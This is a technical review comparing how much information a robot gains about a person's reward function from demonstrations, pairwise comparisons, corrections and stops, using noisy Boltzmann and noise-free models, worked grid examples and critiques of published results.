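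In a corridor of 20 steps, each step offers a red cell and a blue one. The person values one colour at 0.5 and the other at −0.5, and the robot does not know which colour the person prefers. At β = 0.1, a demonstrator steps on the preferred colour 52.5% of the time, and all 20 steps together give the robot 0.035 bits. The robot could instead ask the person to compare an all-red route with an all-blue one, whose total rewards differ by 20. The person would answer correctly 88% of the time, and the robot would gain 0.47 bits, 13 times as much. As in the toy environment with one feature, the comparison gives more information at every finite β above 0, because no demonstration can be stronger evidence than the person's choice between these two routes.

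This example depends on using the same β for both tasks. It assumes that a person who can barely tell the colours apart at each step can still judge whole routes fairly well, because the small differences add up. That is plausible if the demonstrator's errors come from haste or a clumsy controller, but less so if the person has trouble adding up the value of a long route. The comparison would then need its own, lower β.

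### Fewer options or better ones

The demonstration is weak because 80 of its options are cautious, not because it has more options than a comparison. A set of eight good options is at least as informative as two, and often much more so. For example, the robot in the toy environment could offer a menu of all eight extreme options, two for each feature. At β = 1, this menu yields 0.489 bits, about twice as much as the best comparison and three times as much as a demonstration. At β = 0.25, it yields about as much as the comparison of opposite extremes.

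*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on a different problem. Its algorithm learns to classify items, for example words as positive or negative, by asking a person to pick the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring item from a set and label it. The person follows a Boltzmann model, and the algorithm chooses the items to be as informative as possible. Information gain increased with the size of the set. To reach 75% accuracy on word sentiment, the algorithm needed 1,310 answers from simulated annotators when it asked only for labels, but 468 when it asked them to pick one of four words and label it. In a crowdsourced experiment, people took about 6.5 seconds to pick from four words and label one, compared with 4.4 seconds to label a single word. At those speeds, the 468 answers would take 51 minutes, compared with 95 minutes for the 1,310 labels.

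A demonstration differs from such a menu because nobody selects its options, and most of them are usually mediocre.

### Chosen pairs and random pairs

The same rule shows how much the choice of pair matters. If the robot draws two options at random, the variance of their reward difference is, on average, twice the average variance in the demonstration formula. The formula for a pair then divides by four, so a random comparison reveals half as much as a demonstration. If the two options must be different, the figure is higher by a factor of M/(M − 1). With M = 2, this makes the two equal, because a demonstration with only two options is a comparison. In the toy environment at high noise, a random pair reveals 51% as much as a demonstration, while the best pair reveals 274% as much.

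A choice from k random options reveals 1 − 1/k as much as a demonstration. That is half for two options, three-quarters for four and seven-eighths for eight, so most of the options in a large set add very little. Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, reached a similar conclusion about estimating the separate scores of many items when every set of k items is equally common. Under the Boltzmann model, their upper bound on the squared error depends on k only through 1/(1 − 1/k)², which falls from 4 for pairs towards 1 as k grows.

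They also show that how much a choice among more options reveals depends on the kind of noise. The Boltzmann model is equivalent to adding a random error from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, to each option's reward and picking the highest total. Gaussian errors lead to similar diminishing returns as options are added. But for some other distributions, one choice from k options is worth on the order of k² independent comparisons. If people's errors followed one of those distributions, a random comparison could be worth far less than half a demonstration.

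Choosing a comparison carefully helps only if some pairs are more informative than others. In the earlier example with eight goals, all pairs are equally informative before the person has answered anything. Any first comparison between two goals therefore yields 4/7 as much information as a demonstration at high noise, and an even smaller fraction as β rises, so it does not overtake the demonstration unless the robot can ask about groups of goals.

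A poor choice of pairs can also be worse than a random draw. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) studied how the error in estimating the scores of d items depends on which pairs people compare. If n comparisons are spread evenly over all possible pairs, the worst-case squared error grows as d²/n, and no other design can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the items form a chain and people compare only neighbours, the error grows at least as fast as d³/n, because errors accumulate along the chain. The same is true of two large groups of items linked by only one pair. Asking for the best of a few items instead of the better of two changes the error by only a constant factor.

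Careful selection helps much more in other problems. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) finds that learning from passively collected comparisons is generally hard, particularly if the answers are noisy, but that a learner can do it efficiently by choosing its own pairs. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) points out a practical drawback, which is that each new question depends on all the earlier answers, so the robot has to ask its questions one at a time.

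One common way to choose comparisons is to pick the pair whose reward difference has the greatest variance under the learner's current beliefs. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists this among the usual criteria for language models, alongside expected information gain. The two criteria agree when people are very noisy, because the information gain from a pair is then proportional to this variance, but they diverge as people become more reliable. In the toy environment, the variance is 4 for the opposite pair (fastest against slowest) and 2.125 for the mixed pair (fastest against highest). The variance criterion therefore always chooses the opposite pair, although the mixed pair is more informative once β exceeds about 0.9. A larger reward gap helps when people often make mistakes, but it adds almost no information once they nearly always notice the gap.

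### Small gains on both sides

When β is small, both gains shrink with β² while their ratio stays about the same, so a comparison can reveal much more than a demonstration and still reveal very little. At β = 0.1, comparing opposite extremes in the toy environment yields 0.0071 bits, and a demonstration yields 0.0025. The largest possible reward gap between two options is 4, so even if the robot knew which feature to ask about, the person would pick the better extreme only 60% of the time. A comparison can therefore yield at most 0.028 bits, whatever the robot has already learned, and removing all 3 bits of uncertainty would take at least 106 comparisons. At β = 5, a single demonstration removes 2.8 of those bits on average.

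## Noise-free geometry: few queries against unlimited queries

Noise caused the earlier reversal, but comparisons can also overtake demonstrations when the person never makes a mistake, if the robot asks enough questions. β is infinite throughout this section.

As before, each error-free answer gives one or more inequalities in θ. The values of θ that satisfy all of them form the feasible region. If the robot starts with a uniform prior over the directions of θ, an answer that leaves a fraction f of the region removes log₂(1/f) bits of uncertainty, so halving the region removes one bit.

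### One cut or several

A comparison makes one flat cut through the space of reward parameters, while a demonstration makes many, most of them redundant. With two parameters, the possible directions of θ form a disc. One comparison keeps half of the disc, and several cuts leave a wedge with its point at the centre.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The goal is at the top left, the top-middle cell is grey, and the other cells are white. From the top-right corner, a robot can reach the goal through the grey cell or by a detour through three white ones. If the person's reward is −1 for a white cell and −4 for a grey one, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the person will take the detour.

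A demonstration of the detour reveals that white cells are not pleasant, since the person didn't linger on them, and that a grey cell is at least as bad as three white ones. These two constraints leave a wedge of 18.4 degrees out of 360, so the demonstration removes 4.3 bits of uncertainty. A demonstration from the bottom-right corner reveals less, because the shortest route through the grey cell is no shorter there than the one that avoids it. All the robot learns about grey is that it is no better than white, which leaves a wedge of 45 degrees and removes 3 bits.

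Comparing the detour with the grey route, and then with the same detour plus a needless loop, could produce the same 18.4-degree wedge. But only someone who already knew θ would know to pick these two comparisons. The robot would have given the second answer a probability of only about 10%, so that answer removes 3.3 bits of uncertainty. A robot that doesn't know θ gains at most one bit per comparison on average, so it needs at least five comparisons to gain an average of 4.3 bits.

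### A small budget of random queries

Larian and colleagues measured the feasible region on a small grid with two kinds of cell. They drew between 1 and 20 random queries of one type, derived the inequalities that error-free answers would give, and calculated what share of the disc satisfied them all. They repeated this 100 times for each feedback type and number of queries.

At every query budget, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. One demonstration left a narrow wedge, and further demonstrations barely changed it. Comparisons left a wide wedge at first, then shrank it steadily, but came close to demonstrations only after 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and stops levelled off with wide wedges, because later queries cut along much the same directions as earlier ones.

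This figure is about what random comparisons should give. If n comparisons cut the disc at random angles, the average wedge around the true θ is 360/(n + 1) degrees. Five comparisons leave 60 degrees and 19 leave 18 degrees, about as much as the single demonstration from the top-right corner left. Halving the remaining wedge with every question would leave 11 degrees after five comparisons. So these measurements show how little random comparisons reveal, and a robot that chose its questions well might match the demonstration with far fewer.

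In Larian and colleagues' volume measurements, demonstrations have the smallest region at every budget up to 20. They write that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but the evidence for this comes from their analysis of unlimited queries.

### Why comparisons win in the end

When Larian and colleagues allowed unlimited queries on the same grid, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

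In the six-cell example, the detour shows that the penalty for a grey cell is at least three times the penalty for a white one. The person would take the same route whether the grey penalty was 4 or 400 times the white one, and the wedge stays at 18.4 degrees however many demonstrations they give, from whatever starting cell. A comparison can narrow the wedge because it can offer two routes that the person would never take. For example, one route could cross the grey cell, and the other could make the detour with a needless loop, for a total of five white cells. If the person prefers the grey route, the grey penalty is at most five times the white one, and the wedge narrows to 7.1 degrees. Comparing other pairs of bad routes would narrow it further.

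The general proof works by set inclusion:

1. With unlimited comparisons, the person can rank any two trajectories, so the robot has an inequality for every pair whose true rewards differ.
2. Demonstrations give inequalities only between a best trajectory and others with the same starting state. All of these are on the comparison list too.
3. Any θ that satisfies the longer list also satisfies the shorter one, so the comparison region lies inside the demonstration region.
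4. Demonstrations never directly order two suboptimal trajectories. If the demonstration inequalities leave such an ordering open, some θ will satisfy them all and still get the ordering wrong. The comparison region excludes this θ, so it is strictly smaller.

The same argument applies to the other two types. A correction, as modelled here, pairs two trajectories with the same start, and a stop pairs a trajectory with a halted version of itself. The proof also requires that the person prefers the corrected or halted version, a condition missing from the printed definitions of both regions. A corrected trajectory only has to be better than the original, so corrections can rank two suboptimal trajectories. This probably explains why corrections ranked above demonstrations. But the proof shows only that comparisons rank first, and the order of the other three types comes from one small grid.

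The word "strictly" depends on an explicit assumption that the other type leaves some ordering undetermined. This assumption fails if routes on the six-cell grid can be arbitrarily long, because pairs of routes with the same start then determine the exact ratio of the grey cost to the white cost. In that case, comparisons between routes with different starts add nothing, and corrections reveal as much as comparisons do.

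Step 2 also does not account for ties. If a grey cell cost exactly three times as much as a white one, the detour and the grey route would be equally good, and a person who demonstrated both would reveal the exact ratio, leaving a single line. The comparison list has no inequality for a tied pair, so if route length is limited, comparisons would leave a wedge and demonstrations would reveal more. Letting the person answer "exactly equal" would fix the proof.

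Ties also make volume an unreliable measure of ambiguity. Brown and Niekum point out that an exact tie confines θ to a flat slice with zero volume, even if the slice contains many reward functions. An older teaching algorithm that picks demonstrations to minimise volume can therefore stop too early, and it also estimates small volumes poorly when there are many features. On 20 random 9 by 9 grids with eight features, it chose between about 5 and 8 state–action pairs, depending on its settings, and the learner then acted wrongly in 19% to 31% of states. Brown and Niekum's algorithm selects demonstrations until they cover every inequality that matters. It chose 17 pairs on average, and the learner acted wrongly in 0.7% of states.

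The extra precision from unlimited comparisons doesn't change behaviour on the six-cell grid. Every θ inside the 18.4-degree wedge leads to the same best routes, so one demonstration from the top-right corner is enough for zero regret there. The precision can matter on another grid, where avoiding the grey cell might mean crossing six white ones. A robot that has learned only that a grey cell is at least as bad as three white ones can't decide which route to take, but it will cross the grey cell once it learns that grey is no worse than five white cells.

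### Teaching across fifty grids

Larian and colleagues also tested whether feedback on some grids would teach a robot to act well on others. Their simulated teacher knows θ and lists every inequality that feedback on the training grids could produce. It repeatedly picks the grid that adds the most inequalities not yet covered, then picks individual queries on the chosen grids the same way. A baseline picks the same number of queries at random. In both cases, the learner looks for reward parameters that satisfy the resulting inequalities by the widest possible margin.

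One test world consisted of 6 by 6 grids. In the other, LavaMiniGrid, the robot had to reach a goal without touching lava. Its true reward had a weight of −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step. For each world, 50 layouts were generated with the same θ and 10 were held back for testing. The whole procedure was repeated with 10 random seeds.

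With the selective teacher, regret on the held-back layouts was zero in the first world and close to zero in the second, for every feedback type. Random teaching left more regret in both. The table gives the average number of training layouts each teacher used.

| Feedback type | 6 by 6 grids: selective | 6 by 6 grids: random | Lava: selective | Lava: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
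| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Demonstrations needed the fewest layouts, as expected if each one supplies many inequalities. Stops needed fewer than comparisons in the first world but many more in the second. Stops also look worse in a layout-by-layout breakdown of the lava world than in the headline result. Even with selective teaching, they left an average regret of 0.188, while the other three types left none.

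With random teaching in the lava world, however, stops led to lower regret than comparisons, again without noise, even though stops ranked last and comparisons first with unlimited queries. People stop a robot when it is about to enter lava, the feature that matters most, but two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch, so most of the few comparisons were uninformative.

These results come from a setup in which a teacher knows the reward function and a simulated person makes no mistakes. They indicate how little feedback could be enough, but a robot that has to work out what to ask would generally need more.

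### What no amount of feedback can determine

Even unlimited feedback of every type can leave θ ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. For example, feedback from a grid without yellow cells reveals nothing about the value of yellow. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a second environment has a feature difference between two trajectories that is not a weighted sum of the feature differences in the first, then some direction u is at right angles to every feature difference in the first environment but not to this one. Adding any multiple of u to θ changes no answer in the first environment, but a large enough multiple reverses an answer in the second.

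Ambiguity can remain even when no direction is missing, as in the 18.4-degree wedge. For 200 random six-cell layouts, Larian and colleagues calculated the region that every possible optimal demonstration would leave. Some layouts left a thin wedge, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger one.

So far, the reward has been a weighted sum of known features. Skalse and colleagues let each move between states have its own reward, which allows more ambiguity. Potential shaping is one change to the reward that is hard to detect. It gives each state s a number h(s), called its potential, and adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Without discounting, for example, potential shaping could add 5 to the reward for entering a room and subtract 5 from the reward for leaving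 it. Over a complete trajectory, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, so the best route from that state stays the same.

The table summarises what Skalse and colleagues prove for unlimited data, when the robot knows β.

| Data | What remains unknown about moves the data can cover |
|---|---|
| Error-free demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
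| Boltzmann demonstrations | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is split among its chance outcomes |
| Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every start |
| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale of the rewards, and sometimes everything except their order and which are zero |

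Fragments are parts of trajectories and can be as short as one move. If the person prefers a move to no move 73% of the time and β is 1, the move has a reward of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. As with repeated comparisons of one pair, only the person's errors reveal the size of the reward.

How much an error-free person reveals depends on what there is to compare. Skalse and colleagues describe a world in which one move has a positive reward and all others have zero. Every comparison then has the same answer whether that reward is 1 or 1,000. In another world, one action is worth 1 and another 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice is as good as taking the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio of the rewards. On the six-cell grid, white cells similarly serve as a unit for measuring the penalty for grey.

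Knowing only the order of rewards can lead to bad decisions when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a robot can take a certain reward of 1 or toss a coin to win either a prize or nothing. The coin toss is better on average if the prize is worth 3 and worse if it is worth 1.5, but both prizes rank above 1. Most of the data types that Skalse and colleagues studied are sufficient for finding the best policy in the environment where the data came from, but error-free comparisons are a notable exception. Asking people to compare gambles would solve this problem.

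For demonstrations, the usual remedy is a second environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that a single environment does not fully determine the reward when the person follows a Boltzmann model. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to learn. The probabilities of the four actions in each state must add up to one, so behaviour provides only 300 independent numbers, which leaves one undetermined number for each state. If the robot also observes the person in a second environment, where actions have sufficiently different effects or the discount factor differs, it can determine the reward function up to a constant. But if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the observed behaviour become large errors in the inferred reward.

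Error-free demonstrations also don't reveal the reward's scale, and a constant reward is consistent with any behavior. Apart from these two limits, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a small number of environments is enough to identify the reward if the experimenter can design them freely.

A new environment can also make the ambiguity worse if the robot must act there without further feedback. Suppose a step is equally likely to land on a dry tile or a wet one. Demonstrations can reveal at most the average reward of the step. Rewards of 4 for dry and −2 for wet have the same average as 1 for each. If the robot then works on a floor where 90% of steps land on wet tiles, the first pair gives an average of −1.4 and the second still gives 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances differ between the two environments, the average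 reward in the new one could take any value. The problem disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action, not on where the step lands. Boltzmann comparisons of fragments also avoid it, because the person can compare landing on a dry tile with landing on a wet one.

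## Simulated humans: measured information and the order of asking

Exact formulas for information gain exist only for small, simple problems. On larger tasks, researchers replace the person with a program that has its own reward function and β, and let the robot question it. Because they set the true θ, they can measure how close the robot's estimate is and how much reward the robot loses by acting on that estimate. In a study with people, researchers can do this only if they tell the participants which reward function to follow.

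In most of these simulations, the simulated person follows the same Boltzmann model that the robot uses to interpret the answers. If the robot's prior is also right, the average fall in entropy over many runs must equal the robot's expected information gain. The simulation then only approximates a sum that is too long to compute exactly, and it can't show whether real people answer as the model assumes. When the simulated person departs from the model, entropy can be misleading, because the robot can become more certain while its estimate moves away from the truth.

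### The best query of each type

Ghosal and colleagues did this calculation for their coloured grid, with a 10% noise level in the robot's moves. They gave the simulated person the same β for every feedback type, then looked for the most informative starting cell for a demonstration, pair of trajectories for a comparison and planned trajectory for a stop. They plotted the three information gains against β.

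No type of feedback was the most informative at every β. Comparisons gave the robot more information when β was low, and demonstrations gave it more when β was high. Ghosal and colleagues do not state the β at which demonstrations overtake comparisons here, and the crossover near β = 1 in their toy environment does not carry over to the grid. A comparison can yield at most one bit, so the crossover on the grid must happen while both types yield one bit or less.

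We can use the rule for very noisy people to estimate how large the early lead of comparisons could be. Suppose trajectories last 25 steps, and the robot shows one that goes back and forth between two neighbouring red cells and another that does the same between two blue ones. Half the distance between their features is 17.7. A very noisy demonstrator moves almost at random, and on a randomly coloured grid the features of such walks typically lie only about 6 from their average, ignoring the grid's edges. Under the rule, the information revealed grows with the square of these distances, so the comparison should reveal roughly nine times as much as the demonstration.

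The method favours demonstrations in two ways, which makes the lead of comparisons at low β more convincing. There are too many pairs of trajectories to check them all, so the gain from the best comparison found is only a lower bound on the gain from the best possible one. The gains for demonstrations are estimated from small samples, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

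### The case for demonstrations first

A common approach in reward learning is to collect a few demonstrations and then refine the result with comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues use this approach in their DemPref system and offer a theorem in support of the order.

The argument for collecting demonstrations first is simple and quite strong. In this setting, the robot cannot control what a demonstration contains, so it gains nothing by waiting for one. It does choose its questions, and it can choose better ones when it already knows something about the reward function. The total information in a fixed set of answers does not depend on their order, so order can change only which questions the robot asks.

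The theorem compares two orders of asking, each with the same demonstrations and the same number of questions. It does not imply that a demonstration reveals more than a comparison, so it does not conflict with the curves from the coloured grid. If a very noisy person has time for only one answer, the robot should ask for a comparison, and the theorem does not apply because there is no order to choose.

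The proof also has a gap. Its key inequality is that the robot learns at least as much from the questions it picks after the demonstration as from those it would have picked beforehand. For a single question, this is true by definition, because the robot picks the most informative one available. For two or more, it requires that always picking the most informative next question yields the most information in total, a guarantee that Bıyık and colleagues gave up in this paper.

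The inequality fails in a small example. Ten reward functions are equally likely, and the person makes no mistakes. The robot may ask two of three comparisons (A, B and C). The person also gives one demonstration by going left or right.

| Reward functions | A | B | C | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | first option | first option | first option | left |
| 2 | first option | first option | first option | right |
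| 1 | first option | second option | first option | right |
| 1 | second option | first option | first option | right |
| 4 | second option | second option | second option | right |

Before the demonstration, A and B each split the candidates 5–5, while C splits them 6–4. The robot asks A and B and gains 1.72 bits. The demonstration then adds 0.40 bits, for a total of 2.12.

If the demonstration comes first, it yields 0.72 bits. When the person goes right, eight candidates remain. The robot then asks C, because C splits them 4–4 while A and B split them 3–5. But C overlaps heavily with both A and B, and half the time it leaves four candidates that no remaining question can separate. The total is only 1.85 bits.

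The example depends on the list of questions being short. In the model of Pallone and colleagues, an evenly split question is always available, so picking the best next question is optimal and the inequality holds. Under the Boltzmann model, asking for demonstrations first will usually do well, but the theorem does not establish this for more than one question.

The argument also weakens if the robot can influence the demonstration. On the coloured grid, the robot chooses the starting cell, and the best choice depends on what it has already learned. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that when the robot can influence several sources of feedback, the best order may depend on how informative each one is and how much effort it takes.

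### How much the order matters in practice

Bıyık and colleagues tested the order of demonstrations and comparisons on four simulated tasks: a simple linear system, driving, tossing an object into baskets and reaching with a robot arm. They measured alignment, the average cosine similarity between the true θ and the robot's guesses, which reflects accuracy rather than information and is 1 for a perfect estimate. In each of 100 runs per task, the robot asked 15 comparison questions about a new random reward function. They tried adding one demonstration before the questions, adding it afterwards, and leaving it out.

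On these tasks, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better than adding it later. Leaving it out was much worse, especially over the first few questions. The experiments used a single demonstration because the order made hardly any difference when there were more.

Another experiment shows roughly how many comparisons one demonstration replaces. The table gives the number of comparisons the robot needed to reach the same alignment with and without one demonstration.

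| Task | With one demonstration | With none |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar lander | 10 | 35 |
| Robot arm | 10 | 20 |

By this measure, one demonstration was worth 10 to 25 comparisons. This probably overstates the advantage of demonstrations, because they came from a planner that knew the true reward function and so were close to optimal. The robot also chose its comparisons by volume removal, and choosing them by information gain would probably have narrowed the gap.

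More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one for the lunar lander and, early on, for driving. For the robot arm, three were worse than one but better than none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and that several poor ones lead the robot to assign high probability to the wrong reward functions.

The belief update may be another reason why too many demonstrations do harm, because the printed version omits the normalising sum Z(θ). Further demonstrations then concentrate the belief around the direction of their summed features, whether or not θ points that way. For example, the arm's features include its average height above the table, which is never negative. If the update uses this height unadjusted, every demonstration raises the probability that the person likes the arm high, however low they held it. With a correct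 prior and model of the person, extra demonstrations improve alignment on average, so harm from too many is a sign that something in the model is wrong, not that demonstrations are inherently misleading.

Ghosal and colleagues object to the recipe for a different reason. They argue that because the most informative type of feedback depends on β, a robot should estimate how noisy the person is and choose what to ask for on that basis, rather than start with demonstrations by default. This seems right to me as a rule for choosing types of feedback, but the argument about order still largely holds for a robot that will collect both types anyway.

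### Letting the robot pick the type

In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues dropped the fixed order. Before every query, their robot chooses whether to ask for a demonstration, a comparison, a correction or a yes-or-no judgement of a single trajectory. It generates random trajectories from its current state, calculates the information gain of each query it could build from them, and asks the one with the highest gain.

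The experiments used four tasks. Two have eight reward parameters: estimating a list of numbers directly and controlling a simple linear system. The other two have four: landing a spacecraft and placing toppings on a pizza for someone who wants them evenly spaced on the left half. Each run had 20 queries.

When every query type carried the same penalty, the robot asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons in three of the tasks, though it occasionally returned to demonstrations in the lunar lander task. The researchers disabled demonstrations in the direct estimation task because one would have revealed the answer. There the robot asked for corrections in its first 14 to 18 queries and comparisons after that.

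In three tasks, the calculation therefore favored asking for demonstrations first, although no one had imposed that order. This fits the curves of Ghosal and colleagues, because the robot assumed a β of 20 for every type of feedback, which describes a reliable person unless rewards are tiny. The early switch to comparisons also shows how quickly demonstrations lose their value. A comparison yields at most one bit, so whenever the robot preferred one, it must have expected less than a bit from another demonstration. This makes sense when the robot always asks from the same state, because a reliable person would repeat much the same trajectory.

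Fitzgerald and colleagues chose queries by information gain but judged the results by the angle between the estimated and true θ and by the reward of the trajectories the robot then planned. Averaged over the tasks, their robot did better on both measures than DemPref and robots limited to one feedback type. Its advantage was clearest when all 20 queries started from the same state.

The new robot's win over DemPref is limited evidence that choosing between types of feedback helps. The tested version of DemPref always took three demonstrations and then chose comparisons by volume removal. In three of the four tasks, the new robot followed nearly the same order, but it took one demonstration instead of three and used a better criterion to choose its questions. Those two changes could account for much of the difference.

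The information gains behind the robot's choices are also rough. In *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023), the program represents the robot's beliefs as a set of guesses at θ. After each answer, it starts from random guesses and adjusts each one to fit all the answers so far, but deliberately stops early to keep the guesses spread out. The robot's apparent uncertainty therefore depends on both the evidence and when the program stops adjusting.

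The printed formula for corrections gives each possible correction the probability that the person would prefer it to the original in a two-way choice. Over a large set of possible corrections, these probabilities add up to far more than 1. Unless the program rescales them, the resulting score is not an information gain and is biased towards corrections. The long run of corrections in the direct estimation task is therefore hard to interpret.

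The simulated person made no errors when choosing between trajectories and did not follow the robot's model exactly. For instance, it approved any trajectory in the top quarter by reward, while the robot interpreted approval using a Boltzmann formula. The robot still learned well. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that real people will make errors, probably more with some feedback types than with others, and suggest giving each type its own β.

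Another version of the experiment assigned costs to queries: 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no judgement. The robot divided each query's information gain by the logarithm of its cost. A demonstration cost four times as much as a judgement, but because of the logarithm it needed only 1.86 times as many bits to match it. The robot still asked for many more judgements than it had without costs, at the start of the run in the linear system and throughout the run in the lunar lander.

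The best type of feedback can also depend on the form of the reward function. In later simulations, Callaghan compared a robot that learned only how much each feature mattered with one that also had to learn which value of each feature the person wanted. The second robot tended to ask for a wider variety of feedback.

### Thousands of answers and final performance

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six types of feedback across ten environments, including simulated walking robots and highway driving. They trained a neural network on 10,000 items of each type, then trained an agent on the resulting reward function. They measured how much true reward the agent earned and the correlation between the learned and true rewards, but did not measure information.

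Four of the six types of feedback were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two were descriptions, which give a score to a whole group of similar situations, and comparisons between two such groups. These last two generally led to the best agents, but demonstrations did best for a swimming robot.

These results are a poor guide to how much one demonstration reveals, because the learner treated each demonstration as a comparison in which an expert's trajectory beat a random one. That shrinks the choice set from every possible trajectory to two, so each comparison can yield at most one bit on average. It will usually yield much less, since a learner can soon predict that the expert will win. Descriptions, by contrast, gave the learner the average true reward of a group as a number. People would struggle to supply such numbers, and Metz and colleagues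 acknowledge that collecting descriptions from them would be a challenge.

A learned reward function that correlated well with the true one did not reliably produce a good agent. Demonstrations led to near-expert performance for a simulated humanoid despite a low correlation, while agents for a four-legged robot did worse than the expert despite a high one. A correlation over many situations includes differences between the reward functions that never affect what the agent does, as does a count of bits about θ.

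Metz and colleagues also added noise to the feedback. In the two walking and running tasks they show in detail, ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than descriptions did. Demonstrations started with a lower correlation but lost less of it. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise keeps the learner from relying on pairs that are almost equal. Another possibility is that the errors help the learner estimate the size of reward gaps, as they do when a person answers the same comparison repeatedly.

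### What each type leaves uncertain

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, trained a single reward model on several feedback types at once. The model estimates the reward and its variance for each state and action, so they could map where the robot was still unsure. On a 10 by 10 grid, each feedback type left a recognisable pattern on this map.

| Feedback type | What it pinned down | What it left open or got wrong |
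|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Rewards along the demonstrated routes | Large areas away from those routes |
| Comparisons | Rewards over a broader area | Some often-visited cells on the way looked too good |
| Ratings | The location of the goal | Rewards in the area around it |
| Stops | Areas to avoid | What to do instead |

The maps show which cells the queries give information about, but not how many bits each query gives. Halving the standard deviation of a normal distribution lowers its entropy by one bit, but adding up the bits cell by cell would miss much of what a comparison reveals. A comparison concerns the total rewards of two routes, so much of its information is about how the rewards of different cells are related. The model treats uncertainty about each cell as independent, so it does not capture these relationships.

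Baur and colleagues scored performance on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and an agent trained on the true reward gets about 100. On each grid, the learner received one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, separately or in combination. It scored 95 on a grid with sparse rewards from the demonstration alone. It did only moderately well with comparisons alone, though they helped when combined with other types of feedback. With all four types, it scored 100 on two of the three grids.

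These budgets differ too much to rank the types per query, and combining types also gives the model more answers to learn from. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test that fixed the total number of answers. In the continuous-control tasks, such as balancing a pole, combinations still matched or beat the best single type. On the grids, using the whole budget for one informative type was often better than dividing it. Baur and colleagues have not yet used the model's variances to decide what to ask for next.

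## What happens when the assumed noise level is wrong

In most of the simulations above, the robot interpreted each answer with the same β that the simulated person used to produce it. A robot working with real people has to guess β. A wrong guess changes how certain the robot becomes after hearing an answer, but not how much information the answer contains.

### Information and certainty

Suppose a robot considers it equally likely that a person prefers red or blue. The person answers wrongly 25% of the time, but the robot assumes an error rate of 5%. (For two options with a reward gap of 2, these rates correspond to β = 0.55 and β = 1.47.)

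The person answers correctly 75% of the time, but the robot assumes 95%. Each answer of "red" should therefore multiply the odds in favour of red by 75/25 = 3, but the robot multiplies them by 95/5 = 19. If the odds start even and the person says "red" four times and "blue" once, the correct odds are 3³ = 27 to 1, a probability of 96.4%. The robot's odds are 19³ = 6,859 to 1, or 99.99%. Across all possible sets of five answers, the robot is on average 98% confident in the colour it favours, but that colour is wrong 10% of the time.

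The fall in the robot's entropy therefore overstates what it has learned. A more accurate measure is log loss, −log₂ of the probability the robot gives to the true reward function. Before the first answer, the log loss is 1 bit. The table shows the average effect of one answer.

| Person's error rate | Robot assumes | Information in the answer | Fall in entropy | Fall in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
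| 25% | 25% | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 25% | 5% | 0.19 bits | 0.71 bits | −0.14 bits |
| 5% | 25% | 0.71 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.51 bits |
| 5% | 5% | 0.71 bits | 0.71 bits | 0.71 bits |

In the second row, the robot is worse off on average than if it had never asked, because the person often makes mistakes to which the robot assigns almost no probability. In the third row, the robot gives the person's answer too little weight and loses some of the information, but it still gains half a bit.

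### Why overestimating β does more harm

Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry on their coloured grid. A robot that assumed β = 1 had much higher regret than one that knew the true β when the simulated person was very noisy, but similar regret when the person was more reliable than β = 1 implies. They offer an explanation in three propositions.

According to Proposition 1, if the person never errs, the true reward function is a best fit to the answers whatever β the robot assumes. This claim is too strong, because the proof leaves out the normalising sum. Suppose the true parameters are (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and the person correctly picks a route with two more red cells and two fewer yellow ones. At an assumed β of 1, the true parameters give this answer a probability of 88%. The parameters (0.71, 0, 0, −0.71) give it 94% because they widen the reward gap between the routes, so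 they fit better even though they are wrong about blue and green. It is still true that no single answer to a comparison can count heavily against the true reward function, because a person who never errs always picks the option it makes most probable, and that option has a probability of at least 50%.

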